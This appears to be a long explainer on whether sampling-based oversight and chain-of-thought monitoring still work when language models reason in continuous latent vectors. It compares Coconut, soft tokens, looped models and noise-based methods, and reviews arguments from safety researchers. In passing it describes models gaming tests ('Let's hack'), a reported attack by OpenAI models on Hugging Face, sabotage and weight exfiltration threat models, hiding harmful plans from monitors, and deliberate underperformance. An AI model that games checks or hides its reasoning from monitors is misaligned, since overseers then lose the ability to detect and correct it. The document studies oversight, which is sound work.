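# Can sampling-based oversight survive if AI reasoning moves into continuous latent states?

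## How sampled reasoning is overseen, and what changes when thoughts are vectors

Sampling-based oversight is a way of checking and steering a language model's reasoning. Developers have the model work through the same problem several times in writing, score the attempts, and act on the best one. The method relies on the chain of thought that current reasoning models already write before answering, an intermediate text in which they set up the problem, calculate, and sometimes revisit a mistake. People can read that text, and a second model can grade it line by line. Because the writing is partly random, repeated attempts usually give developers different texts to choose between.

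Researchers have also built models that use latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are vectors (lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers inside the network) and only the answer is text. The main attraction is efficiency, because prose is a wordy way to do arithmetic and a few vectors can sometimes replace a paragraph. Whether the oversight tools still work on such a model depends on which properties of text they rely on.

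### How a model draws a token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word-piece from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network reads everything written so far and ends with a vector h, its last hidden state. A final matrix W turns h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, write the step as

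p = softmax(W · h)

In token sampling, the program picks one token at random according to p, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If the text ends in "3 × 12 =" and the model gives "36" a probability of 0.93 and "34" a probability of 0.03, most runs continue with 36, but about three in a hundred continue with 34. In those runs, the model generates the rest of the text with 34 as part of its input. The probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an unlikely token lowers it.

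The draw also discards much of the information in h. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Koriagin and colleagues use, h holds 1,536 numbers and the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Only the identity of the drawn token passes from the top of the network back to its input, and that carries at most about 17 bits. This is a discrete bottleneck, a point where the network can pass on only one item from a finite set.

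### Three tools on one problem

Maya buys three boxes of twelve pens and gives away eight pens. How many does she have left? Suppose a model produces three trajectories (complete runs of reasoning) for this problem. The step scores in the table are invented, but a trained scorer gives numbers of this kind.

| Run | First step | Later steps | Answer | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
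| A | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | 12 − 8 = 4 | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 + 4 = 28 | 28 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.82 |
| C | 3 × 12 = 34 | 34 − 8 = 26 | 26 | 0.08, 0.90 | 0.07 |

Best-of-N, the simplest tool, draws N trajectories, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives the rule as i\* = argmax r(i), where r(i) is the score of run i. The scorer can be an outcome reward model, which rates only the finished run. If it gave A 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.2, the program would return A, but the low score for C would not show where C went wrong. Majority voting, a common point of comparison, needs no scorer. Here, 28 beats 26 by two votes to one. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

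Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N trajectories is correct. No selector can do better than this. Maya's problem counts as covered, but if all three runs had produced 26, no scorer could have selected a correct answer.

A process reward model scores each intermediate step. In the example, it gives "3 × 12 = 34" a score of 0.08, which locates the mistake. It barely penalizes the subtraction in run C, because 34 − 8 is 26. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained such a scorer at OpenAI on about 800,000 human labels and used it for best-of-N selection, solving 78 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. They ranked whole solutions by multiplying the step scores, as in the last column of the table, so a single low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score.

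Human labels are expensive, so most developers use a shortcut, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. A model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the step is labeled correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer. A capable model continuing run C from its first line may well notice that 34 is wrong, correct it and reach 28, in which case the wrong step gets a positive label. The shortcut therefore measures whether a run can still succeed from a given step, even if the step itself is false.

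Tree search scores runs before they are finished. In beam search, the simplest version, the program holds K partial runs, extends each by one step in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best K. With K = 2 on Maya's problem, the first round has three candidates, with scores of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.08. The search drops the lowest, "3 × 12 = 34", before generating its second step, and uses the saved computation to try new continuations of the other two. Some versions also backtrack, returning to an earlier fork when every continuation of a branch scores poorly. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early demonstration, raised GPT-4's success rate at a number puzzle from 4 to 74 percent by having it propose, rate and prune partial solutions.

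These tools remain in use. *GPRM* (November 2026) tests a new process reward model with both best-of-8 selection and guided search. At each step of the search, the model generates eight complete candidate solutions that share the steps already fixed. The reward model rates the current step of each candidate in light of the steps that follow it, and the search adds a step rated correct to the solution.

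### What a sampled token supplies

All three tools depend on the same small event, the drawing of a text token, and that event supplies four different things.

Sampling tokens makes runs differ, as A, B and C do. It also gives each step a probability, which a program can use to rank runs without a scorer, and which the usual reinforcement-learning methods need to make rewarded steps more likely. Each token is also a discrete branch point. After "3 × 12 =", the model has a definite list of possible continuations, and a search can return to that place and take another one. Finally, the tokens leave a record that people can read. If the model writes 34, a teacher, an auditor or another model can find it.

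Ordinary text has all four of these properties, but a system can lose some and keep others. A model that always takes the most probable token writes the same text every time, so it loses variety but keeps its probabilities, branch points and readable record. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a model called NF-CoT whose thoughts are vectors. For each vector, the network computes a mean and a spread, which the program uses to draw at random. Runs therefore differ and each thought has an exact probability density, but there is no finite list of next thoughts and no text. Tu and colleagues translate some of the vectors into words, but they treat the translations as rough probes, not as faithful explanations of the model's reasoning. Repairing one property therefore shouldn't be counted as repairing the others.

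Readable text does not guarantee successful oversight, even in ordinary models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four questions: whether a trace is visible, whether it reflects the computation inside the network, whether researchers can isolate a compact causal mechanism in that computation, and whether a monitor can catch the behaviour of interest. In their study of reasoning about security vulnerabilities, measurements inside the network showed that the relevant information was present and affected the output. Yet a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common category. Latent reasoning should therefore be compared with text reasoning as it is, including its flaws.

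### Feeding the thought straight back

In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the design that set off much of the current work, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They took GPT-2, a small model even then, and removed sampling from its reasoning phase. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the latent phase. For a fixed number of steps, the last hidden state h goes directly back in as the next input, instead of going through W to become a choice of word. A second marker closes the phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

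Each of these vectors is a latent thought. You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, condense the procedure into one rule:

h(t+1) = f(h(1..t), x)

Here x is the question, h(1..t) stands for all the thoughts so far, and f is the network with its trained weights. The first thought depends only on x, and each later thought depends only on x and the thoughts before it. Because the rule contains no random term, the question fixes the entire sequence. If the model is given Maya's problem three times, it computes the same vectors each time.

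The model can still sample when it writes its answer, so it may produce 28 on one run and 26 on another. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* that this helps little because all these answers start from the same line of thought. Choosing among them means choosing among different wordings of a conclusion, while the reasoning stays the same.

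*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule with a different training method. It passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, and uses six thoughts per problem. The same model acts as a teacher that works through a written solution and a student that works through vectors, and training pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the GPT-2 version reached 43.7 percent, against 44.1 percent for the same model with a written chain of thought. This accuracy explains why people take the approach seriously. Shen and colleagues averaged the written-chain baseline over ten runs because it involves sampling, but reported a single run each for CODI and Coconut, which are deterministic and would have given the same numbers every time.

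Latent reasoning removes the probabilities of thoughts as well as their variety. Hao and colleagues state that the model's next-token distribution is "not defined" during the latent phase. As a diagnostic, researchers still multiply a thought by W to see which words it lies closest to. The resulting figures describe the vector in terms of words, not how likely the model was to have that thought, since it could have had no other.

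Branching fails for a related reason, which is that a vector doesn't come with a list of alternatives. Between any two points in the space there are more points, most of them meaningless to the network, so a search program would first have to construct the options to compare. Hao and colleagues argue that a single latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once, which would let the network do something like a breadth-first search internally. Even if they are right, an external scorer couldn't access the branches, because they are inside the vector. The evidence for this internal search has also weakened, because Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a control model that had Coconut's training schedule but no feedback of hidden states.

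Coconut's training does not require the model to keep a readable record of its reasoning. It replaces written steps in the training examples with latent thoughts and rewards the model for predicting the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this encourages latent thoughts to be useful for what comes next, not to compress the sentences they replaced, so a step such as "3 × 12 = 36" need not be recoverable from any of the vectors. Existing process reward models read text and therefore cannot score the vectors, as You and colleagues note. Researchers can instead train probes on the vectors or decoders that turn them into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that, with such substitutes, whether latent reasoning is harder to monitor than text depends on the task and the monitor. Aswal and colleagues are more cautious and recommend treating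 latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

### Three families and what each one loses

Coconut and CODI represent one family of "latent reasoning" methods, but the term also covers at least two others that are much closer to ordinary text. The table describes the basic form of each, without added noise or other added randomness.

| Family | Variety between runs | Probability for each step | Discrete branch point | Readable record |
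|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states fed back (Coconut, CODI) | lost | lost | lost | lost, except through probes and decoders |
| Soft tokens | lost | lost for the step taken; word probabilities remain | lost | partly kept |
| Looped models | kept | kept | kept | kept for each token; nothing in between |

A soft token is a weighted average of several token embeddings, an embedding being the vector through which a token enters the network. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) sets out the contrast with ordinary decoding: the model computes the same probabilities as before, but the program uses them as mixing weights and draws nothing. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

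s = p(1)·e(1) + p(2)·e(2) + … + p(V)·e(V)

After "3 × 12 =", the next input would be a mixture of 93 percent "36", 3 percent "34" and traces of other tokens. The same question always gives the same mixture, so *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes the result as a deterministic chain. Koriagin and colleagues add that a soft token has no log-probability because it isn't sampled from a distribution. To get runs that differ, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) has to reintroduce randomness, for instance with Gumbel-softmax, which makes a random, nearly discrete choice while still letting training gradients flow through it.

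Unlike Coconut, this approach leaves something to read, because the weights show which words were in contention at every step and a reader can print the heaviest one each time. *Soft Thinking* (2025) does this and gets legible working, which in one multiplication example is 96 tokens long, compared with 157 for the ordinary chain of thought. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) directly tests whether such a printout fairly reflects what the network did. Every 50 steps, the experimenters ran the network once with the soft token and once with only its top word, and compared the internal states. The differences were small in both a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. That supports reading the top word, at least for models with no special training in soft tokens. It is less reassuring for models trained to use the mixture. In the method of Koriagin and colleagues, the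 1.5-billion-parameter model mixes 12,288 learned directions instead of the words in its vocabulary. Those directions start as copies of word embeddings, but training can then move them away from those embeddings.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, change something else. They run the same layers several times before emitting a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

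h(0) = P(x), h(r+1) = F(h(r)), y = G(h(R))

where P prepares the input, F is the block that repeats, R is the number of passes and G turns the final state into a prediction. The index r counts passes through the network within one token, whereas t in Coconut's rule counts positions in the sequence. Le and colleagues leave Coconut out of the category on these grounds. The best-known example, Huginn, comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*; it has 3.5 billion parameters and a repeating block of four layers.

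After its last pass, a looped model has an ordinary set of probabilities and draws an ordinary token, so best-of-N, process reward models and tree search all apply to its text without modification. But the text covers less of the model's work. Thirty-two passes through a four-layer block put 128 layers of computation behind each token, and with enough passes a model could solve Maya's whole problem internally and write "28" as its first word. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this precise with a construction in which each written token stands for L consecutive steps and the steps in between remain in the recurrent state. The measure to track is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Looping increases this depth, even though the oversight tools still appear to work.

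A trained model may lack a capacity that is possible in theory. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn solved far more GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps than when the instructions suppressed them. It also reports little sign of structured step-by-step reasoning inside the loop. The accuracy gap matters for oversight because it shows that Huginn still needed to write down its reasoning to do well, but looped models with better training may not.

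### Choosing right answers and overseeing a model

The worked example was about getting a sum right, and most published experiments with these tools are also about getting correct answers. Selecting for accuracy means using the scores to return a correct answer more often, which can be measured with just an answer key. Overseeing a model means finding out whether its reasoning is acceptable and intervening when it isn't, even if no answer key exists or the answer itself is fine.

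A fourth run on Maya's problem might read "3 × 12 = 34; 34 − 8 = 28", where two mistakes cancel out. A selector that aims at accuracy should return this run, since 28 is correct. An overseer should reject it, because a model that reasons like this will go wrong on the next problem, and because in other settings the faulty line might be a false claim about a patient or a plan to get round a restriction. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this difference early on in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Supervising only final answers produced about as many right answers as supervising steps. But it took step-level feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to cut the share of right answers with faulty steps behind them from 14.0 percent in the best earlier work to 3.4 percent.

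The clearest evidence that a model can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other comes from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba. They trained process reward models on labels from different sources and gave each model two tests. In the first, the model had to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem, across seven sets of problems. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The second test is scored by F1, which here balances how often the model finds the first error against how often it recognizes a correct solution.

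| Source of step labels | Accuracy with best-of-8 | F1 at finding the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from eight completions per step | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three scorers rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The gaps in accuracy are small, and simple majority voting, at 66.2, beat all three, so it would be wrong to conclude that human labels make bad selectors. The gaps in the other column are large. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would have picked the scorer that was worst at detecting mistakes.

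Zhang and colleagues also found how this can happen. In several published process reward models, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40 percent of the time. These scorers still rated every line, but they had shifted towards checking answers. When a solution had a right answer but a flawed step, like the fourth run above, most of the openly available scorers caught fewer than half of the flaws. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current scorers of several designs still often give high marks to steps that are plausible but wrong. However, the two aims do not have to conflict. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the training examples on which the automatic method and the language-model judge agreed about where the error was, the new scorer of the same size did better on both tests, with 67.6 and 73.5.

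This affects how to interpret the experiments on latent models, nearly all of which measure accuracy on mathematics with small networks. Those results are still relevant to oversight. Selection and oversight both need runs that differ and a scorer that can tell them apart, so a method that cannot raise accuracy gives an overseer very little to work with. Accuracy also affects whether anyone adopts a method. Lightman and colleagues made this point about process supervision, which they considered safer and which was also more accurate in their tests, so developers had no performance reason to avoid it.

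A gain in accuracy does not show whether the scorer recognised sound steps or learned which runs tend to end in correct answers. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two because their solutions were in text. Annotators read runs with correct answers and marked the false lines. They would have no lines to mark if the working were six vectors instead of text.

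## Four answers to whether this oversight can continue

Researchers disagree about how much that loss matters, partly because they want different things from the tools. Some expect to rebuild sampling and scoring inside the continuous space. Others want to put a discrete choice back into the network. Many safety researchers care mainly that people can read the reasoning, so they want developers to keep it in text. A smaller group doubts that text was ever that informative and would rather learn to read the vectors.

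A person can hold several of these views at once. The researchers who rebuild the tools or restore a discrete choice write mostly about accuracy and efficiency, and rarely about safety. They mostly leave it to others to show how their arguments support oversight.

### Rebuild the tools in continuous space

Latent models lack variation between runs and a score for ranking them, and You et al. set out to supply both. Neither has to come from a vocabulary, because best-of-N works with any set of differing runs and a way to score them.

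They create the variation with noise, which they choose with some care because arbitrary noise can ruin the reasoning. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty due to gaps in what a model has learned from uncertainty due to ambiguity in the input. To simulate the first kind, You and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network so that each run comes from a slightly different model. To simulate the second, they add a small random vector to each thought. On Maya's problem, one altered run might multiply first and another subtract first. Ideally, the runs spread out where the model's uncertainty is high and stay together where it is low.

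For the ranking they train a latent reward model, a scorer that reads thoughts as vectors:

r(t) = g(x, h(1..t))

The question x and the thoughts h(1..t) are as in Coconut's rule, and g is the reasoning network with an extra output that produces a single number. The training labels come from the same shortcut used for text, which is to finish the run several times from each thought. As with text, an unsound thought can still score well.

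Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, go further and argue that the vectors already contain the signal a scorer needs. They study Huginn, whose repeating block starts from a random state, so the same question can lead to different internal runs without added noise. Thoughts that end in right answers tend to converge on similar paths, while those that end in wrong answers scatter, and a small classifier can learn the difference. They extend the idea to ordinary language models by treating the states of successive layers as a chain of thoughts. A text scorer depends on the format of its subject, usually mathematics. Vectors have the same form whatever the topic, so one scorer that takes little compute might work for many subjects.

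Du and colleagues also explain why a program might not want to take the top-scoring run every time. They choose run z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

where p(z) is the probability that the model produces the run, r(z) is its score, and β sets how far to trust the scorer. Suppose two runs are equally likely and score 0.95 and 0.90. With β at 0.1, the rule picks the higher one about 1.6 times as often as the other. With β at 0.01, it picks it about 150 times as often. As β approaches zero the rule turns into best-of-N, which in their view works well only with a nearly perfect scorer, because strict selection also exploits the scorer's mistakes. Their program never has to calculate p(z). It draws a batch of runs from the model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, so it can do without the probabilities that latent reasoning removes.

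Wang and colleagues hold a conditional version of this view. Coconut's training grades only the text that the model writes, so nothing in it teaches the model to represent sound and unsound thoughts differently, and a scorer may have little basis for telling them apart. They would change the training first, for instance by teaching the model to give right and wrong reasoning clearly different vectors. They also point out that only the model that produced a latent thought can interpret it, so they had to build their scorers from Coconut itself. With text, a developer can have a different model check the reasoning, perhaps an older and better understood one. A scorer built from the model under review could share its blind spots.

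On this view, oversight needs variety and a usable score. The learned scorer replaces step probabilities, a program can create branch points by disturbing the same thought in several ways, and nobody has to read the reasoning. The view would be hard to defend if noisy runs rarely found right answers that the undisturbed run had missed, or if scorers couldn't pick out those answers even after the retraining that Wang and colleagues recommend.

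Du and colleagues define a good latent thought as one that leads to a correct answer. They acknowledge that their rewards may not capture safety or helpfulness, and they leave open whether the vectors separate by those qualities. If no scorer could distinguish honest from dishonest routes to the same answer, an overseer would learn nothing about honesty from the rebuilt tools.

### Put a discrete choice back into the network

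Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the trouble to the continuous vectors themselves in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* A language model's training signals are discrete symbols, and a continuous thought has no symbol to match.

Reasoning in latent states causes problems from the start of training. Normally, the model receives the correct earlier tokens and is scored on its predictions of every next token in one pass. Latent thoughts have no correct vectors to supply in advance, so the program often has to compute them one after another. Reinforcement learning is also harder, because without clear boundaries between steps it is difficult to tell which step led to the reward.

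Small errors can also build up when the model feeds its hidden state straight back in as the next input. Suppose the hidden state is slightly off when the model writes "36". Sampling removes the error because only the choice of "36" passes on to the next step. If the model fed the vector back instead, the error would carry over.

Chang and colleagues therefore give the model a new vocabulary for thoughts. They compress written reasoning into vectors, group the vectors into a finite set of codes, and add these codes to the model's ordinary tokens. The model then samples its next thought from a softmax, as it does a word, and a separate decoder can turn a series of codes back into sentences. During reinforcement learning, a second model with fixed weights tries to answer the question from the decoded sentences. If it succeeds, the run earns an extra reward. A smaller fix is Gumbel-softmax,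 which adds a random choice to soft tokens.

This approach appeals to an overseer because one change could restore all four properties of a sampled token. Different draws give different runs, every code has a probability, a search program can list the alternatives, and the decoder provides something to read. Developers could also keep their existing methods for search and reinforcement learning.

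The main concern is that the decoder might keep printing a code's old meaning if later training changed how the model used that code. A code has only the meaning that training gave it, unlike a word such as "multiply", which also has a meaning outside the model because people use it. Gumbel-softmax avoids this problem because it has no decoder, but it doesn't provide a new readable record either.

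Two kinds of result would count against this view. If plain noise gave runs that were just as varied and easy to score, the discrete choice would be unnecessary. And if swapping one code for another didn't affect the answer, or if the decoded sentences didn't match what the model went on to do, overseers could sample codes the way they sample tokens, but the samples wouldn't help them oversee the model.

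### Keep the reasoning in text

Many safety researchers value sampled tokens mainly because they leave a record. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the fullest case for protecting that record. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

The answers start from how a transformer, the standard network behind language models, stores its intermediate results. Information moves up through the layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written text to the scratchpad people use for a hard mathematics problem. A chain of dependent steps that is too long for the layers has to pass through that text.

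Korbak and colleagues then claim that the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, probably take long planning. They also claim that models tend to use words the way people do because they learn from human writing. If both claims hold, a model that could carry out such a plan would have to write part of it down in language that people understand. On easier tasks, a model may still think aloud out of habit, which can help a monitor, but the absence of harmful reasoning in what it writes is weak evidence of safety.

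A model may write down incriminating thoughts because reinforcement learning on results rewards the final output and leaves the chain of thought ungraded. The chain of thought can therefore contain intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. For example, models that exploit flaws in their tests often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chain of thought.

Repeated sampling gives an overseer a way to act on such a discovery. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where another attempt is easy to draw. The program can discard a suspicious action and ask the model to try again. This is close to best-of-N with a safety monitor as the scorer, and it requires both runs that differ and text the monitor can read.

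"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the chance to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning on results might make this reasoning less like plain English. Training models to give answers people like might also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Latent reasoning could remove the need to write the reasoning down.

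Korbak and colleagues also list process supervision, an existing oversight tool, as a threat. If developers train a model on the scores of its steps, it may learn to write steps that score well instead of the steps it follows. Using the same scorer only to choose among runs does not change the model's weights. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training on steps, because it might make models reason more safely, and they would consider accepting a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment.

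The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has proposed a similar norm. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, offer similar insight.

The issue became pressing in September 2026, when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The model reportedly uses recurrent depth, the looping technique used in Huginn. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

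*OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute, describes a more specific worry from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. Shlegeris was unsure whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he expected that many more loops would destroy monitorability. Investigators would then lose a main source of evidence after incidents such as OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting harder, but denied that architectural changes were the cause. He called strengthening it a core research goal.

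Outsiders had little means of settling this disagreement. A week later, Redwood Research proposed a way to change that in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Redwood argues that companies are trading off performance against monitorability, and that the public has a strong interest in seeing how they do it. It asks for regular, independently verified reports on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth.

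Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could give an outside evaluator enough information without access to the architecture. The reports should also cover internal prototypes once these match the best public models from six months earlier, because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

Redwood also wants companies to stress-test their models and let outside experts examine the full results. In one test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a monitor reads its chain of thought. Testers first tell the model to avoid being caught, then improve the instructions, and then train it to hide what it is doing. They need some training because the model might otherwise do badly at hiding on purpose. If a looped model still couldn't hide its plans after this training, there would be less reason to worry about looping. Companies would also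 publish a policy stating which architectures concern them, which results would reassure them, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

On this view, oversight depends above all on a readable record that the model needs to do its work. Models that carried out long, harmful plans while writing innocent-looking text would be evidence against this view. If tools could catch as much misconduct from vectors as monitors catch from words, there would be no reason to insist on text. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous acts take little reasoning, and that a model can do its most harmful reasoning in its activations (the numbers inside the network) while the text looks harmless.

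### Read the internals instead

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from those concessions and see little point in building oversight around text that is partial and may not last. The argument that latent reasoning benefits safety comes mostly from online discussion, and its defenders hold it tentatively.

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that readable chains of thought will fail before models become powerful enough for the failure to matter most. Its reason, which Korbak and colleagues also give, is that the same weights write thoughts and answers, so training the answers also changes the thoughts. The author thinks this training would affect latent thoughts less, because they already look so different from output text. Using separate weights for thinking and answering might protect them further.

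The author also thinks latent thoughts could be easier to interpret. Once a model's text is no longer plain English, an investigator has to make sense of many odd tokens that all influence one another. A latent thought may pack the same idea into a single vector, and a good tool for translating vectors into words might reveal more than a written chain would have. This comparison assumes equally capable models, so it leaves out the danger that latent reasoning makes models more capable.

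The author rates the main point as about 80 percent likely to be false, and considers its weakest part the assumption that packing thoughts together helps, since a vector that mixes several ideas may be harder to read than a sentence. One commenter doubted that latent reasoning compresses thoughts at all, because they understood it to keep the internal representation uncompressed. Another defended text as a series of checkpoints that people can understand, without which the computation can become arbitrarily tangled. The same commenter said that 99 percent of a text-based model's reasoning happens between the layers and is never written down, so researchers have to solve the problem of reading internals either way.

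Another writer on LessWrong accepts that vectors are harder to read but argues that they could avoid a problem in training. The random choice of a token blocks gradients, which are used to adjust the model's weights. For tasks with no exact way to mark an answer, such as writing a good joke, developers therefore usually train a reward model to score answers, and the language model can learn to produce bad answers that score well. Gradients can pass through a chain of vectors, so developers could collect examples of good answers and train the whole chain to make them more likely, without a reward model. The writer admits that agents, which act in an environment over many steps, would still need reinforcement learning.

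Commenters objected that reinforcement learning can pursue the same objective with sampled tokens, so the difference is one of efficiency. One of them pointed out that being easier to train doesn't make a model better aligned, so the post also needs to assume that direct gradients lead to a more benign model than trial and error does. Another argued that good answers in training guarantee little about the process that produces them, and that text at least lets developers inspect and correct a small part of that process. The writer replied that in practice the alternatives would push developers back to reward models.

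Sources other than these posts also support reading internals. The Frontier Model Forum says interpretability could one day replace or even exceed chain-of-thought monitoring, though it does not yet. Du and colleagues' work on ordinary language models lends support too, since their scorer uses information from the layers that isn't available to a monitor of the text.

People who hold this view still want a readable record, but they expect to get it by translating latent states. They have little need for step probabilities or branch points, and those who argue from gradients see the random draw as an obstacle. The view would fail if translations were least reliable when a model's reasoning was deceptive. Suppose a developer trains a translator to recover the request that led to a latent thought. "I'll write this code carefully" and "I'll write this code with a hidden flaw" can both follow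 from the same request, so the translator could print the same sentence for both and still do well in training.

### Where the answers part

These positions conflict on six questions that experiments can address.

1. Does added noise give a latent model other lines of thought, or only damaged copies of the same one? Without useful alternatives, rebuilding best-of-N in continuous space has nothing to select from.
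2. Does a random discrete choice restore what token sampling gave? Chang and colleagues expect it to make thoughts trainable, scorable and translatable, but it could also restore variety alone.
3. Can a scorer pick the better of several latent runs? Du and colleagues think the vectors already show which runs are going well, while Wang and colleagues think training has to put that information there.
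4. Can tree search branch and prune over latent thoughts? You and colleagues would create the branches with noise, whereas a vocabulary of codes would supply a list of them.
5. Can people check what a latent score rewards? A scorer trained only on right answers may also favor things that an overseer would reject.
6. How much of frontier models' reasoning still passes through sampled tokens? The more of it that does, the more there is for Korbak and colleagues to protect. If models already do most of their difficult reasoning internally, developers will need tools that read vectors even if they never adopt a design like Coconut.

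## Whether added noise yields useful alternative lines of thought

The question determines all of Coconut's thoughts, so a developer who wants different runs has to add randomness from outside or train the model to produce it. Several methods do this while keeping every thought a continuous vector. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by coverage, which measures accuracy and is only indirect evidence about oversight.

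### Where the randomness enters

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction p of the network's units, began as a training technique. Developers normally turn it off once the model is in use, but they leave it on to sample latent runs. You et al. randomly choose a new set of units to switch off for every thought, and find that a p between 0.1 and 0.3 suits models built on GPT-2. Wang et al. keep dropout on while the model computes its thoughts and turn it off while the model writes its answer, which confines the randomness to the reasoning.

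Gaussian noise leaves the network alone and alters the thoughts:

h\*(t) = h(t) + ε(t), with ε(t) drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The program adds a random number, drawn independently from a bell curve of width σ, to each coordinate of the thought, and the network computes the next thought from the altered vector. You et al. recommend a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for models built on Llama-3.2-1B. Because σ stays fixed while the thoughts vary in size, the same noise disturbs some steps much more than others. Dropout makes the runs differ by a similar amount at every step.

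The looped model Huginn needs neither method, because a developer can get another run by drawing a new random starting state. The coverage tests by You et al. did not include Huginn, so their results may not apply to it.

The remaining methods learn a distribution over thoughts. CoLaR compresses a written chain into fewer latent steps, and an extra output called a latent head predicts a distribution from which the program draws the next thought. LaDiR uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to refine random noise into a whole block of thoughts over about 30 passes. NF-CoT, the model of Tu and colleagues, draws its thoughts from left to right in a single pass. *GTS* (2026) describes a lighter option, a small trained sampler that attaches to a frozen latent model. The sampler predicts from the current thought how much noise to add and in which directions, because a fixed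 setting tends to explore too little when it is weak and to scatter the runs when it is strong.

### Which methods give a thought a probability

The probability of a thought matters mainly for reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

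A(k) = r(k) − average of all r

In the three runs on Maya's problem, A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, so the average is 2/3 and the advantages are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers the probability of those in C. Neither step works for plain Coconut. Its latent runs are identical, so when answer decoding is nearly deterministic, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Even if the rewards differed, the latent thoughts would have no probabilities to raise or lower.

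| Method | What the program draws | Probability of each thought |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Which units to switch off | None, though a program can estimate one |
| Gaussian noise | A vector to add to the thought | Known, but it reflects only the size of the noise |
| Random start (Huginn) | The first internal state | None after the start |
| CoLaR | The thought itself | Available from the latent head |
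| LaDiR | Noise that the model refines | Too hard to compute |
| NF-CoT | The thought itself | Exact |

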